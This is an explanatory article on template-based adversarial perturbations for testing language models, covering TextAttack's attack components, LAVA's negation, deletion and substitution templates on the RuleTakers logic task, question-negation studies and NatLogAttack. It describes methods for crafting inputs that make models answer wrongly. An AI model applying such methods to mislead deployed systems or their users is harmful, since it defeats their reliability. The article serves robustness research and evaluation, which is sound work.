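# Template-based text perturbations: how they keep adversarial examples grammatical and what a fixed template set leaves untested

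## What template-based perturbations are and the problem they address

A template-based text perturbation is a fixed rule for rewriting a text, such as putting "not" into a sentence or deleting a sentence. To test a language model, researchers apply the rule to a question the model answers correctly, work out the correct answer to the new version, and check whether the model still gets it right. Working out the new answer takes the most care, because even a tiny edit can change it.

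Suppose a model receives these four sentences:

> Anne is kind. Bob is young. All kind people are nice. All young people are quiet.

The four sentences are the *context*. The model has to decide whether a further statement, the *query*, is true, counting as true only what follows from the context. Here the query is "Anne is nice", and the correct answer is true. Replacing "kind" with "gentle" in the first sentence hardly changes the text for most readers, but no rule covers gentle people, so the query no longer follows and the correct answer becomes false. A tester who assumes that synonyms are harmless will still expect "true" and will record a failure when the model correctly answers "false". Changing the query to "Anne is not nice" is an equally small edit, but the tester knows that it reverses the correct answer.

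### Adversarial examples and the parts of an attack

An *adversarial example* is an input altered so that a model answers wrongly although a correct answer exists. The model under attack is called the *victim*. The term comes from image recognition, where *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced it for pictures with changes too slight to see that could still change a network's prediction at will. In an example from *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a network may recognise the panda in one picture but miss it in a copy that looks identical to any human.

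For text, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, a software library with sixteen published attacks, split every attack into four parts:

- a goal function, which determines whether the attack has succeeded, usually by checking the victim's answer;
- a transformation, which generates candidate edits;
- constraints, which exclude candidates that break the grammar, say, or stray too far from the original;
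- a search method, which queries the victim and picks out the promising candidates.

In their example, a classifier built on the language model BERT rates the film review excerpt "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. The TextFooler attack replaces "perfect" with "spotless", and the rating becomes negative with 100% confidence. The attack's goal is to make the classifier give any wrong label. Its transformation replaces a word with a neighbour in an embedding space, a numerical map where similar words are close together. Its constraints require the new word to be the same part of speech and the sentence to keep a similar meaning, as measured by a second model. Its search ranks the words by their importance to the classifier's prediction and tries the most important first.

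*Searching for a Search Method* (2020) defines the search space as the set of texts that the transformation can produce from one input and that also satisfy the constraints. A better search method can find more of the adversarial examples in that set but none outside it, so it is useful to consider the search method separately from the transformation and the constraints.

Attacks are usually measured by their *success rate*, the share of attempts that make the victim model answer wrongly. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing which edits were allowed and which texts were attacked. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, kept TextFooler's search but tightened its constraints until human judges agreed, on average, that the edits preserved the meaning. On one set of film reviews, the success rate dropped from 86.6% to 10.6%.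 Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, attacked only texts that the model had classified correctly, so that its ordinary mistakes would not count as successes.

### Why text is harder than images

A small edit to an image is hard to see and leaves the correct answer unchanged, since a panda with slightly altered pixels is still a panda. Alzantot and colleagues point out that in text, by contrast, a reader can see every change of wording, and replacing one word can drastically alter a document's meaning. Some edits below the level of wording are exceptions. TextAttack's documentation lists an attack that inserts invisible characters or swaps letters for look-alikes, but this tests how a system reads character codes more than how it handles language.

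Words are also discrete. An image attack can change a pixel slightly in whichever direction pushes the prediction towards an error. There is no halfway point between "kind" and "gentle", so a text attack has to replace whole words, and any replacement may make the sentence ungrammatical.

A tester can use an edit that changes the correct answer if there is a reliable way to compute the new one. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, is stricter than it needs to be on this point. It requires that the edit leave the "should-be" output unchanged, because an example loses its purpose if the correct output and the model's output both change. Negating Anne's query changes the correct answer in a way the tester can compute, and being able to use such edits is a large part of what makes templates attractive.

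### Grammatical, fluent, valid, in-distribution

Discussions of whether an edit is a good one tend to run four requirements together.

A text is *grammatical* if it obeys the rules of grammar, which software can check reasonably well. TextFooler turned "A grating, emaciated flick" into "A grates, lanky flick", which is ungrammatical. A text is *fluent* if it reads like something a competent writer would produce. "Gargantuan character interaction", made from "Great character interaction", is grammatical, but it is hard to imagine a reviewer writing it. A text can also be fluent but ungrammatical. People make grammatical mistakes all the time, as *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) observes, so an error need not make a text look tampered with.

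An attack is *valid* if the tester's recorded answer is correct, so validity depends on the answer as well as the text. If the correct answer to "Anne is gentle" is "false", a test that records "true" is invalid, even though the sentence is grammatical and fluent. Some current benchmarks check for validity explicitly. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), an edit meant to preserve meaning must leave the numbers and the correct answer unchanged and pass a validity check before the test enters the collection.

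Finally, a text is *in-distribution* if the process that produced the original data is as likely to produce it as the original texts. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) pursued an early version of this aim in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*. They searched for adversarial examples within the region that real data occupy, because the usual perturbations were often unnatural. In-distribution texts make failures easier to diagnose, because when a victim model fails on a text unlike its training data, the tester cannot tell whether the cause is poor reasoning or unfamiliar input.

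A text can be in-distribution and still be unnatural. A dataset prominent in the work on templates contains the sentence "If someone does not eat the cat then they do not eat the dog," which is typical of that dataset but which nobody would write. Being in-distribution is therefore separate from *realism*, which is how closely a text resembles what people write where the model will be used.

### What a template is

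A *template* is a deterministic rule that maps a text matching some pattern to a rewritten text. *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers* (Gaskell, Miao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rule that turns "The entity is attribute" into "The entity is not attribute", so that "Anne is nice" becomes "Anne is not nice". If the pattern matches only sentences of the form its author had in mind, every output is grammatical, because the author has in effect checked them all at once. Determinism also makes studies easier to compare, since two studies that apply the same edit with the same settings get the same transformation. This is one reason for *perturber* (2026), a service with a catalogue of 68 named text perturbations.

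A template alone does not guarantee that a perturbation is valid. *FaithformBench* (2026) includes a set of rewriting rules for corrupting steps in mathematical arguments. The rules are fully reproducible, but they occasionally turn "17 is odd" into "13 is odd", which is also true, so the step is not corrupted. A tester therefore needs to know how a rule affects the truth of the text, or else check each output separately.

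Synonym substitution works on nearly any English text, which no negation rule does, but it doesn't guarantee that the correct answer stays the same. In the procedure of Alzantot and colleagues, the program picks a word at random, looks up its eight nearest neighbours in an embedding space, keeps the four that best fit the surrounding words, and inserts the one that most raises the victim model's score for the wrong label. A genetic algorithm then recombines the most promising results over up to twenty rounds. In one review, "terrible" acting became "horrific" acting and "kids" became "youngsters", and the model's prediction changed from negative to positive. No step computes the correct answer for the altered text, so the procedure relies on near neighbours preserving it. Free rewriting, in which a language model composes the altered text, as in *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), allows a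 wider range of changes with even less assurance that the answer is preserved. With templates, the tester knows what each edit does, but the attack can make only edits written in advance.

### The RuleTakers task

Much of the detailed evidence on templates comes from a single task, reasoning from rules written in English. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) asked whether transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, could learn to do this. They named the resulting models RuleTakers, a name now also used for the dataset.

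A data generator first writes a small random logic program of up to 16 facts and 9 rules, and a formal reasoner derives everything that follows from it. The generator then picks some statements that follow and some that do not, negates some of them for variety, and balances the true and false answers. Finally, simple templates translate the logic into English. For example, is(X, Young) ∧ is(X, Round) → is(X, Kind) becomes "If someone is young and round then they are kind."

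The word "template" has two uses here. Clark and colleagues' templates turn logic into English, while perturbation templates rewrite English sentences as other English sentences. The two work well together because the generator produces sentences of only a few shapes, which a rewriting rule can easily match, and every sentence has a logical form from which a program can recompute the answer after an edit.

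Questions differ in *depth*, the number of reasoning steps they require. Given "Bob is big", "Big people are rough" and "All rough people are green", it takes two steps to reach "Bob is green". A depth-zero question can be answered from the stated facts alone. The dataset includes questions up to depth five.

Every query has to come out true or false, so the task needs a convention for statements that the context leaves open. It uses the *closed-world assumption*: whatever does not follow from the context counts as false. *Negation as failure* applies the same idea inside a rule, so that a condition of the form "not abnormal" holds whenever "abnormal" cannot be derived. A cut-down version of a classic puzzle that Clark and colleagues borrow shows both at work:

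> If someone is a bird and not abnormal then they can fly. If someone is a bird and wounded then they are abnormal. Colin is a bird. Colin is wounded.

Colin is a wounded bird and therefore abnormal, so the first rule does not apply. Nothing else in the context would let him fly, so "Colin can fly" is false under the closed-world assumption. If we delete the last sentence, nothing shows that Colin is wounded, and so nothing shows that he is abnormal. The condition "not abnormal" then holds, and "Colin can fly" becomes true. Deleting a fact can therefore add a conclusion, so a tester cannot assume that deletion only removes them.

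The convention sometimes conflicts with ordinary English. Clark and colleagues note that, given only the sentence "If my car does not have gas then it is not working", their system concludes that the car is not working, because it cannot prove that the car has gas. Most people would say they don't know. Whether an attack is valid therefore depends on the convention used, which differs even between similar datasets. According to *FOL-Proof* (2026), a failed derivation can support a negative answer in the benchmark ProofWriter, whereas PrOntoQA, a similar benchmark, requires a derivation of the query or of its explicit opposite.

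Current models do not reliably follow the convention even when the prompt spells it out. In *ClosureBench*, Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026) use the example of a record that shows software passed its tests but doesn't include whether anyone approved its release. The claim that someone approved it is false if the record is complete, but unknown if the record may be incomplete (the *open-world assumption*). They gave six models the same facts under different conventions and stated each time which one applied. Accuracy on the closed-world versions ranged from 69% to nearly 100%. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 93.6% of all the questions correctly, but it got every version right in only 77.4% of the scenarios where the answer depended on the convention. A general-purpose model's wrong answer to a RuleTakers-style question therefore may not mean that it failed to chain rules together.

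Clark and colleagues worked mainly with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. They trained it on the task, where it reached 99% accuracy, so its errors are harder to attribute to an unfamiliar convention. They also ran a simple perturbation test on theories without negation, deleting each sentence of the context in turn. When the deleted sentence was irrelevant to the proof, the model kept its correct answer over 99% of the time. When the proof depended on the sentence, the correct answer always changed from true to false, but the model changed its answer in only 81% of cases.

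Gaskell and colleagues developed this sort of probing into a full attack called LAVA. It combines three templates (negating the query, deleting sentences from the context, and replacing a fact with a rule that yields the same fact) with a solver that recomputes the correct answer and a trained network that chooses the edits. RoBERTa-large, the strongest model they attacked, answered 99.3% of the original questions correctly, but LAVA's attack success rate against it was 28.6%.

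LAVA was tested only on RoBERTa models, so its figures are now out of date. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) tested eight recent reasoning models on chains of rules written in Prolog, a programming language that avoids the ambiguities of English. All eight were nearly perfect at shallow depths, but most were near chance beyond depth ten, which is twice the maximum depth in RuleTakers.

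The kinds of edit remain more relevant than the reported numbers. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) tested models from the BERT, Qwen2 and TinyLlama families with rule deletion, contradictory rules and logic-preserving rewrites. The rewrites had little effect on accuracy, while explicit contradictions reduced it to zero, although the correct answer is debatable when a context contradicts itself. Negated questions have clearer correct answers. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that recent models repeat their original answer to a negated question in 37–71% of cases, for example answering "Madrid" when asked which city is *not* the capital of Spain.

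## Writing the templates for a controlled language

A controlled language has a small vocabulary and a fixed grammar, so the author of a template can work out in advance every kind of sentence it will meet. The English of the RuleTakers dataset is a good example. Clark and colleagues built it from a grammar that fits in a few lines:

- A context is one or more statements, each of which is a fact or a rule.
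- A fact gives an entity an attribute ("Bob is big") or relates it to another entity ("The cat chases the dog").
- A rule has one or more facts as its conditions and a single fact as its conclusion.
- Every fact has a polarity, positive or negative, which determines whether the English contains "not".

Gaskell and colleagues wrote three templates for LAVA, and each changes one part of this structure. In the table, q is the query, a and b are facts, and a → c is the rule "if a then c".

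| Template | What it matches | What it puts there instead | The edit in logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question flipping | The query | The negation of the query | q becomes ¬q |
| Sentence elimination | Any sentence in the context | Nothing | {a, b, a → c} becomes, for example, {b, a → c} |
| Equivalence substitution | A fact in the context | A rule that concludes this fact from other facts in the context | {a, b, a → c} becomes {b, a → c, b → a} |

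In English, a could be "Anne is kind", b "Bob is young" and c "Anne is nice", which gives this context:

> Anne is kind. Bob is young. If Anne is kind then Anne is nice.

If the query is "Anne is nice", the correct answer is true.

### Question flipping

To flip a query about an attribute, the template puts "not" after "is", as in "Anne is not nice". For a relation, it also adds a verb and changes the main one, so "The bald eagle likes the cat" becomes "The bald eagle does not like the cat". If the query is already negative, as many in the dataset are, the template removes the "not". Under the closed-world assumption, flipping the query always reverses the correct answer.

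The template tests whether "not" changes the model's answer at all. Gaskell and colleagues included it because of the experiments in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019), which gave language models statements with a blank to fill in, then the same statements negated. BERT-large's first choice was "fly" for both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___". On 20,006 facts from Wikidata, its first choice stayed the same 45% of the time, compared with 89% for a version of ELMo, an older model.

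They also found that training can remove the weakness. They trained a BERT model from scratch on an invented corpus about 200 subjects and 20 adjectives, with as many negative sentences as positive ones. It was poor at filling in the blanks in unseen sentences, but after further training to classify sentences as true or false, it got every test sentence right. LAVA's victim models had similar training, on data that already contained negated queries, which may be why flipping adds little to the attack. When Gaskell and colleagues removed flipping, the success rate against RoBERTa-large fell only from 28.6% to 25.1%.

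### Sentence elimination

This template matches any sentence in the context and deletes it. Deleting "Anne is kind" changes the correct answer to false, because nothing then shows that Anne is nice, while deleting "Bob is young" leaves the answer true. The template's author cannot know in advance whether a deletion will change the answer, so LAVA passes the edited context to a solver.

Deletion tests whether the model's answer depends on the whole proof. Gaskell and colleagues read through the successful attacks and found a common type of failure on questions with deeper proofs. LAVA would delete one of the stated facts from which the proof starts, which changed the correct answer but not the victim's answer. They attribute this to the victim working backwards from the query and stopping too early. In the example above, it would get from "Anne is nice" to the rule about Anne and never check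 whether she is kind. This explanation is an interpretation of examples, and they give no count of how often the pattern occurred.

### Equivalence substitution

This template matches a fact and replaces it with a rule that has the same fact as its conclusion. LAVA draws the conditions at random from the other facts in the context. "Anne is kind" might become "If Bob is young then Anne is kind", which gives:

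> If Bob is young then Anne is kind. Bob is young. If Anne is kind then Anne is nice.

Anne is still nice, but the proof now uses two rules instead of one, so the template tests whether the model can follow a longer chain to the same conclusion.

It also puts facts where they are no longer asserted. For example, "If Dave is big then Erin is big" leaves open whether Dave is big. Gaskell and colleagues found that the victim model often erred when the query was one of a rule's conditions, which suggests that the model was partly matching words.

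### Why the output stays grammatical

Suppose every text in a dataset belongs to some language L, and each template turns any text in L into another text in L. Then a text from the dataset stays in L after any number of edits in any order, because each edit starts from a text in L. In mathematical terms, L is *closed* under the templates, so checking each template once also covers every sequence of edits.

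LAVA's three operations are easy to check against the grammar. Flipping changes the polarity of a fact, and the grammar allows both polarities. Elimination removes one statement from a context, which is allowed as long as at least one remains. Substitution replaces a fact with a rule made entirely of facts, which is how the grammar defines a rule. Gaskell and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they leave out the measurements of grammaticality and fluency that earlier studies of attacks report.

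Whether question flipping stays within the controlled language depends on the grammar. In the example grammar for *ruletaker*, the Allen Institute for AI's later rewrite of the RuleTakers generator, facts outside rules are always positive, and queries follow the same pattern. The grammar can produce the query "Lion is nice" but not "Lion is not nice", so question flipping produces a sentence outside this language at the first edit. The flipped sentence is good English, but a model trained only on data from this grammar would never have seen a negated query.

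Templates also have to preserve constraints that the grammar doesn't enforce. For example, Unigram, the generator in *Scaling Synthetic Logical Reasoning Datasets* (2024), has an extra constraint against sentences like "Mary likes Mary", which its grammar would otherwise allow. Similarly, LAVA's substitution rule takes its conditions from the *other* facts, so it cannot produce "If Anne is kind then Anne is kind".

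### Where the guarantee fails

A template fails most simply when a sentence does not fit its pattern. Clark and colleagues also made a version of their dataset in which crowdworkers reworded the facts and rules, producing sentences such as "Alan, who is round, red, kind, and also green, tends to be rather blue." A strict template would leave this sentence unchanged. A looser one that inserted "not" after the first "is" would produce "Alan, who is not round, red, kind, and also green, tends to be rather blue", which is grammatical but does not negate the main claim, that Alan tends to be rather blue.

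An edit that changes the subject of a sentence can break grammatical agreement. For example, the original dataset contains the rule "If someone is furry then they like the cat." A template that replaced "someone" with "the rabbit" would also have to change "they like" to "it likes". LAVA's substitution rule avoids this problem by copying whole facts into the new rule, so each verb keeps its original subject. The resulting rule is a bit repetitive.

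Pronouns can do more damage, because they can change what a text means while leaving it grammatical. The reworded dataset has this pair of sentences:

> Charlie has green teeth and rough skin. People also notice his blue eyes.

Suppose a text has a sentence about Bob, then one about Charlie's teeth, then one that says "his" eyes are blue, meaning Charlie's. If sentence elimination removes the sentence about Charlie's teeth, "his" now refers to Bob. The text then says that Bob has blue eyes, but the logical form, which the solver uses to compute its answer, still describes Charlie as blue. Deleting whole sentences is safe in the original dataset because its pronouns never refer back to an earlier sentence.

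Pronouns can also be ambiguous within a sentence. Gaskell and colleagues found that victim models often failed on rules that mix names and variables, such as "if Anne likes John and someone is happy then they like Beth". Here "they" should mean the happy person but could be read as Anne or John. None of LAVA's templates can create such a rule, but a template that added a condition about Anne to a rule about "someone" easily could.

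Finally, one template may produce a sentence that another cannot handle. A negation template that only handles positive sentences would turn "Anne is not nice" into "Anne is not not nice", which is outside the language. Equivalence substitution matches facts, so once it has turned a fact into a rule, it cannot match that sentence again. The result is still in the language, but the order of the edits affects which ones are possible. LAVA avoids this by selecting all its edits from the original text. The template author must still decide what happens when the attack selects the same fact for both deletion and replacement.

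Equivalence substitution can create rules that are grammatical but unlike anything in the training data, such as "If Bob is young then Anne is kind". Clark and colleagues' generator would never produce that rule, because the subject of a conclusion must already appear in the conditions, as in "If Bob is not green then Bob is nice". Gaskell and colleagues' claim that their templates keep the attacks linguistically aligned with the original data is therefore doubtful for equivalence substitution.

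Clark and colleagues tested their models on hand-written problems about electrical circuits. On the most complex set, the model trained on questions up to depth five scored 76.7%, while a model trained only up to depth one scored 97.5%. The models with deeper training made nearly all their errors on queries that matched the conclusion of a rule whose conditions did not hold, particularly when the subject of the query was not the subject of any condition. Clark and colleagues attributed this to how rare such cases were in the training data. Some of LAVA's successes may therefore come from an unfamiliar shape of rule rather than from the extra step.

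### When a substituted fact no longer follows

Replacing a with b → a preserves the answer only if b holds. In the example, "If Bob is young then Anne is kind" can replace "Anne is kind" because the context also says that Bob is young. If another edit deletes "Bob is young", it is no longer possible to derive that Anne is kind, or therefore that she is nice.

This happens in the example attack that Gaskell and colleagues print. The original query is "Dave is not big", which is false because the context states that Dave is big. LAVA flips the query to "Dave is big". It replaces the fact about Dave with "If Fiona is round and Charlie is furry then Dave is big", and it deletes both "Fiona is round" and "Charlie is furry". "Dave is big" no longer follows from the context, so the correct answer is false, but the victim model answered true. "Erin is big" no longer follows either, because LAVA made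 it depend on Dave being big. After three substitutions and three deletions, only "Fiona is blue" follows from the context. The attack is valid because the solver worked out the answer from the edited context, but the substitutions were not equivalences.

*A Common View on Strong, Uniform, and Other Notions of Equivalence* (Woltran, 2007) defines two logic programs as equivalent in the ordinary sense if they give the same output, and as *strongly* equivalent if one can replace the other inside any larger program without changing the output. The fact a and the rule b → a are not equivalent even in the ordinary sense, because the rule alone proves nothing. But {a, b} and {b → a, b} are strongly equivalent, because the same conclusions follow whatever sentences a tester adds to both.

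Strong equivalence covers only additions, however, and sentence elimination removes sentences. If b is removed from both sets, one still contains a, but nothing follows from the other. Eiter, Fink and Woltran (2005), in *Semantical Characterizations and Complexity of Equivalences in Answer Set Programming*, mention update equivalence, which also specifies which rules may be deleted. An attack that combines substitution with elimination needs this notion.

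Even adding information becomes risky if a template's condition is inferred from the context rather than stated in it. Suppose a context states that Colin is a bird, that birds fly unless they are abnormal, and that Colin is happy. A template could replace the last fact with "If Colin can fly then Colin is happy", and the context would still imply that he is happy. If a later edit added "Colin is abnormal", he could no longer fly, and the context would no longer imply that he is happy, as it would have with the original fact. LAVA avoids this by using only stated facts as conditions, and it has no template that adds new information anyway.

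Two substitutions can also undermine each other without any deletion. Suppose the attack replaces "Anne is kind" and "Bob is young" at the same time, each with a rule that depends on the other:

> If Bob is young then Anne is kind. If Anne is kind then Bob is young.

Each replacement would be harmless on its own. Together they prove neither fact, because there is nowhere for the reasoning to start. *Abduction in Well-Founded Semantics and Generalized Stable Models* uses this pattern, "p if q" and "q if p", to illustrate an unfounded set, meaning roughly a group of statements that count as false because any attempt to derive them only leads round in a circle. (A circle that runs through a "not" is worse, since the solver may then return no answer at all.)

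LAVA's published example shows that one replaced fact can serve as a condition for another, so random sampling will sometimes make replaced facts depend on each other in a circle. If the attack replaces three of the eight facts in a context and chooses the conditions for each independently and at random from the other seven, about 7% of the edited contexts contain a circle when each rule has one condition. This rises to about 26% when each rule has two conditions, as in the published example.

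The author can easily prevent circles by numbering the facts and letting each new rule use only lower-numbered facts as its conditions. If the attack also never deletes a fact that a new rule relies on, every replaced fact still follows. But these restrictions would have ruled out the published attack on Dave. The author can instead drop them and let the solver compute the answer, as LAVA does. The attacks are then still valid, but some of them test whether the model detects a missing or circular justification, when the template was meant to test whether it can follow an extra step.

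### Keeping the edits under control

The case of Charlie's blue eyes shows why a template should change the text and its logical form in the same operation, and why the author must check that they still match. Gaskell and colleagues apply every edit to both. Allenai's format makes this fairly easy because it stores each example in three forms: the sentence "Lion is nice.", the grammar's version, + ( nice 'lion' ), and the solver's version, query(nice('lion')).

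Another option is to edit only the logical form and regenerate the English from it. This makes a mismatch between the two unlikely, but the wording may change in places the template never touched, because the original generator picks at random between up to three phrasings of a rule, such as "All kind people are nice" and "If someone is kind then they are nice". Regenerating only the edited sentences is better, because a change in the model's answer then cannot come from accidental rewording elsewhere.

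Testers should also be able to turn off each template separately. The attack's code repository, *LAVA* by alexgaskell10, has one script for rerunning the attack with individual templates removed and another for varying the number of edits. The success rate against RoBERTa-large fell by almost two thirds, to 10.0%, without sentence elimination, and to 10.9% without equivalence substitution. So each of these templates achieves much less without the other, which makes sense if many attacks work like the one on Dave, where substitution made a fact depend on others and elimination then removed them. A tester who had only the combined figure might have credited either template with most of the effect.

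Finally, the program should log the template used for each edit, the sentence before and after, and any random choices. Equivalence substitution is deterministic only once the program has picked the conditions, so nobody can reproduce an attack without knowing those conditions. With a log, a tester can take the seven edits in the Dave example, undo them one at a time, recompute the answer each time, and see which ones the victim's mistake depends on. The log should also record when a template matched nothing, because otherwise a template that never applied will look the same as one that the victim handled perfectly.

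## Writing templates for ordinary English

LAVA's templates work because their author knows every kind of sentence they will be applied to, so checking each template once covers all of its output. Nobody has a complete list of the kinds of sentences in ordinary English, so a template for ordinary text has to start with a *parser*, a program that works out a sentence's grammatical structure, and apply its pattern to that structure.

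In "The dog that is barking belongs to Anne," putting "not" after the first "is" would negate the wrong part, as in the earlier sentence about Alan. A *dependency parser* links each word to the word it depends on, so its output shows that "belongs" is the main verb and "is barking" only describes the dog. To negate the sentence, the template also has to add a verb, as LAVA's template does for relations, giving "does not belong" (linguists call this *do-support*).

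Parsers make mistakes, and no set of rules covers every construction, so researchers check a sample of the output by hand. *Understanding by Understanding Not* (Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues, 2021) negates Wikipedia sentences with rules that match patterns in the dependency structure and then move, replace or insert words. A native English speaker reviewed 100 of the results and found 94 correct. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (Rezaei and Blanco, 2025) reports 96 correct out of 100 with rules that also adjust nearby words, so that "It displayed some images" becomes "It didn't display any images." These samples are too small to distinguish the two rates reliably.

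A 4% error rate is tolerable in training data, which is what Rezaei and Blanco wanted, but it matters more in a test. If a model really fails on 5% of negated sentences and the template garbles another 4%, the recorded failure rate could be almost 9%.

Their rules also exclude a lot of text: questions, sentences with more than one negation word, and sentences where the negation modifies something other than the main verb. Rezaei and Blanco asked GPT-4 and Llama 2 to make the edits instead, but the models kept changing other parts of the sentence, perhaps because negating a Wikipedia sentence usually makes it false.

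### Negating questions from existing benchmarks

Yoon and colleagues negated questions, which the earlier rules avoided. Their October 2026 study took its material from six benchmarks: PopQA and RippleEdits for factual knowledge, PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds for logical reasoning, and GQA and PTR for questions about images. The program makes each edit in five steps:

1. **Find the relation that the question asks about.** "Who influenced the field of work of Vail Thorne?" contains two relations, Thorne's field and the people who influenced it, and the template should negate only the second. Several of the benchmarks store a structured version of each question, whose last operation shows which relation to negate. For PopQA, the program relies on the wording of the question and the known position of its subject.
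2. **Parse the question.** The parser spaCy locates the verb and any auxiliary, and separates the main clause from clauses that only describe something.
3. **Insert the negation.** Each question gets four versions, with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". For example, "What is the capital of India?" becomes "What is never the capital of India?"
4. **Supply do-support where necessary.** The "not" version of the question about Thorne begins "Who did not influence". The program then changes the original to "Who did influence", so that the two still differ only in the negation. "Never" can go directly before "influenced".
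5. **Check the edit.** The program confirms that nothing else changed and that the negation applies to the intended verb.

Negating a true-or-false query gives one new correct answer, but "What is not the capital of India?" has countless correct answers, so the study tests whether the model's answer changes. If the original question had several correct answers, a model could ignore the negation, give a different one of them, and pass. Yoon and colleagues therefore dropped PhantomWiki questions with several answers.

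The five steps produced 126,756 pairs of original and negated questions. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then judged every pair on three criteria. The last concerns *scope*, the part of a sentence that a negation applies to. Three of the authors also judged 240 of the pairs.

| Criterion | Pairs that failed | Agreement between the model and the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| The negated question is grammatical | 0.97% | 96.67% |
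| The negation has one clear reading | 5.07% | 90.42% |
| The negation applies to the whole of the original statement | 16.90% | 84.58% |
| At least one of the above | 17.13% | |

The rules nearly always produced grammatical English, but according to the judge, about one edit in six did not mean what the template's author intended.

The word "never" accounted for 84.29% of the scope failures. Each question has one version with "never", so about 57% of the "never" versions failed in this way, compared with under 4% of the others. The judge objected that "never" adds a reference to time. For example, Calcutta, a former capital of India, is a good answer to "What is not the capital of India?" but a doubtful one to "What is never the capital of India?" A template author who tested only "not" would have missed this problem.

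It is less clear whether all these failures are real. All three human judges agreed on scope for only 77% of the pairs, and for 71% of those with "never". Across all three criteria, Cohen's kappa between the model and the human majority was 0.334, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa tends to be low when nearly everything passes, as it did here, but this is still weak support for the exact failure rates. Yoon and colleagues think the judge was too strict about "never". If so, the filter discarded some good tests, which does less harm than keeping bad ones.

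The filter left 105,048 pairs, and Yoon and colleagues used 52,743 of them to test eight models. They counted only cases where the model had answered the original question correctly, and measured how often it gave the same answer to the negated question. Averaged across the benchmarks, this rate ranged from 37.4% for the best model, the older open model Gemma 3-27B, to 71.1% for the worst, Llama 3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 39.7% and GPT-5.6 Luna 52.0%. The rate also varied widely between benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 5's was 26.3% on GQA but 65.1% on SynthWorlds.

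GPT-5.6 Luna was therefore one of the tested models and judged both the questions and the answers. It may have filtered out questions that it tends to misread, though its score shows no obvious benefit. It was much more reliable as a judge of answers, with a kappa of 0.92 against human judges.

The models were more likely to repeat an answer if they had been confident in it, or if it was the answer they most often gave to negated questions of that type. For example, a model that usually answers "Paris" when asked what is *not* a country's capital will usually be right, except when the country is France.

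Because the paired questions differ in one expression, Yoon and colleagues could also line them up word by word and compare the model's internal activity. In Gemma 3-12B, they examined an attention head, a component that draws information from earlier words. When the model changed its answer, negation cut this head's attention to words such as "Spain" from 36.3% to 8.6%. When the model wrongly repeated its answer, attention still fell, but less, from 38.1% to 17.2%. This comparison would be much harder with freely rewritten questions, where many words change at once.

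### When "not" does not negate

In ordinary English, people can use "not" in a question to ask for agreement. "Is it not correct that Anne is kind?" often means "Anne is kind, isn't she?", and someone who answers "yes" has understood the question.

In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models whether conclusions containing words like "probably" and "might" followed from short premises. One comparison measured the effect of wording, using questions with the same content and expected answer but different forms of negation. Accuracy was 52.3% when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% when it used "not correct" or "not valid".

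Some of the strongest models showed the largest gaps. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 78.1% to 20.8%, while its share of "yes" answers rose from 10.0% to 66.4%. This would be expected if it took the "not" questions as requests for agreement. Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the models may do better in normal use. Still, "Is it incorrect that...?" is the safer template, because the recorded answer to "Is it not correct that...?" depends on a reading that many English speakers would not choose. Neither a parser nor a grammar check will catch this problem.

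### Replacing words with natural logic

*NatLogAttack* (Zheng and Zhu, 2023) describes an attack that replaces, inserts and deletes words in addition to using negation, and uses logic to predict how the edits affect the correct answer. It targets *natural language inference*, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (a *neutral* pair). The attack edits only the hypothesis.

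The main idea is *monotonicity*. "Some dogs are barking" entails "Some animals are barking", because all dogs are animals. "No dogs are barking" entails "No puppies are barking" but not "No animals are barking", because a seal might be barking. A position is *upward monotone* if replacing a word there with a more general one keeps the sentence true, as after "some", and *downward monotone* if a more specific word does, as after "no". Other words create both kinds of position. According to *Monotonicity Marking from Universal Dependency Trees* (Chen and Gao, 2021), "every" makes its noun downward monotone and what follows upward monotone, so "Every dog barks" entails "Every puppy makes a noise".

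NatLogAttack describes how two words or two sentences are related with seven relations from earlier work on natural logic:

| Relation between x and y | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | x and y cover the same things | mommy, mother |
| Forward entailment | Every x is a y, but not the reverse | bird, animal |
| Reverse entailment | Every y is an x, but not the reverse | animal, bird |
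| Negation | Everything is either x or y, and nothing is both | human, nonhuman |
| Alternation | Nothing is both, but some things are neither | bird, dog |
| Cover | Everything is x or y, and some things are both | animal, nonhuman |
| Independence | None of the above | red, weak |

The attack uses the first five, because cover is rare and independence says too little.

The attack chooses an edit based on the target label. Suppose the premise is "No animals are barking" and the hypothesis is "No dogs are barking", so the correct label is entailment, and the edit must preserve it. The new hypothesis must then follow from the old one, which requires equivalence or forward entailment between the two sentences. A Stanford parser marks "dogs" as being in a downward position, where forward entailment between sentences requires reverse entailment between words. The attack therefore searches WordNet,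 a database of word relations, for a more specific word than "dogs", which might give "No puppies are barking". If the hypothesis had begun with "some", the attack would have looked for a more general word.

It can also try to change the label. To turn entailment into contradiction, for instance, it negates the hypothesis or replaces a word with an incompatible one. But it does not turn contradictions into neutral pairs, or neutral pairs into anything else, because the original label is not enough to predict the new one.

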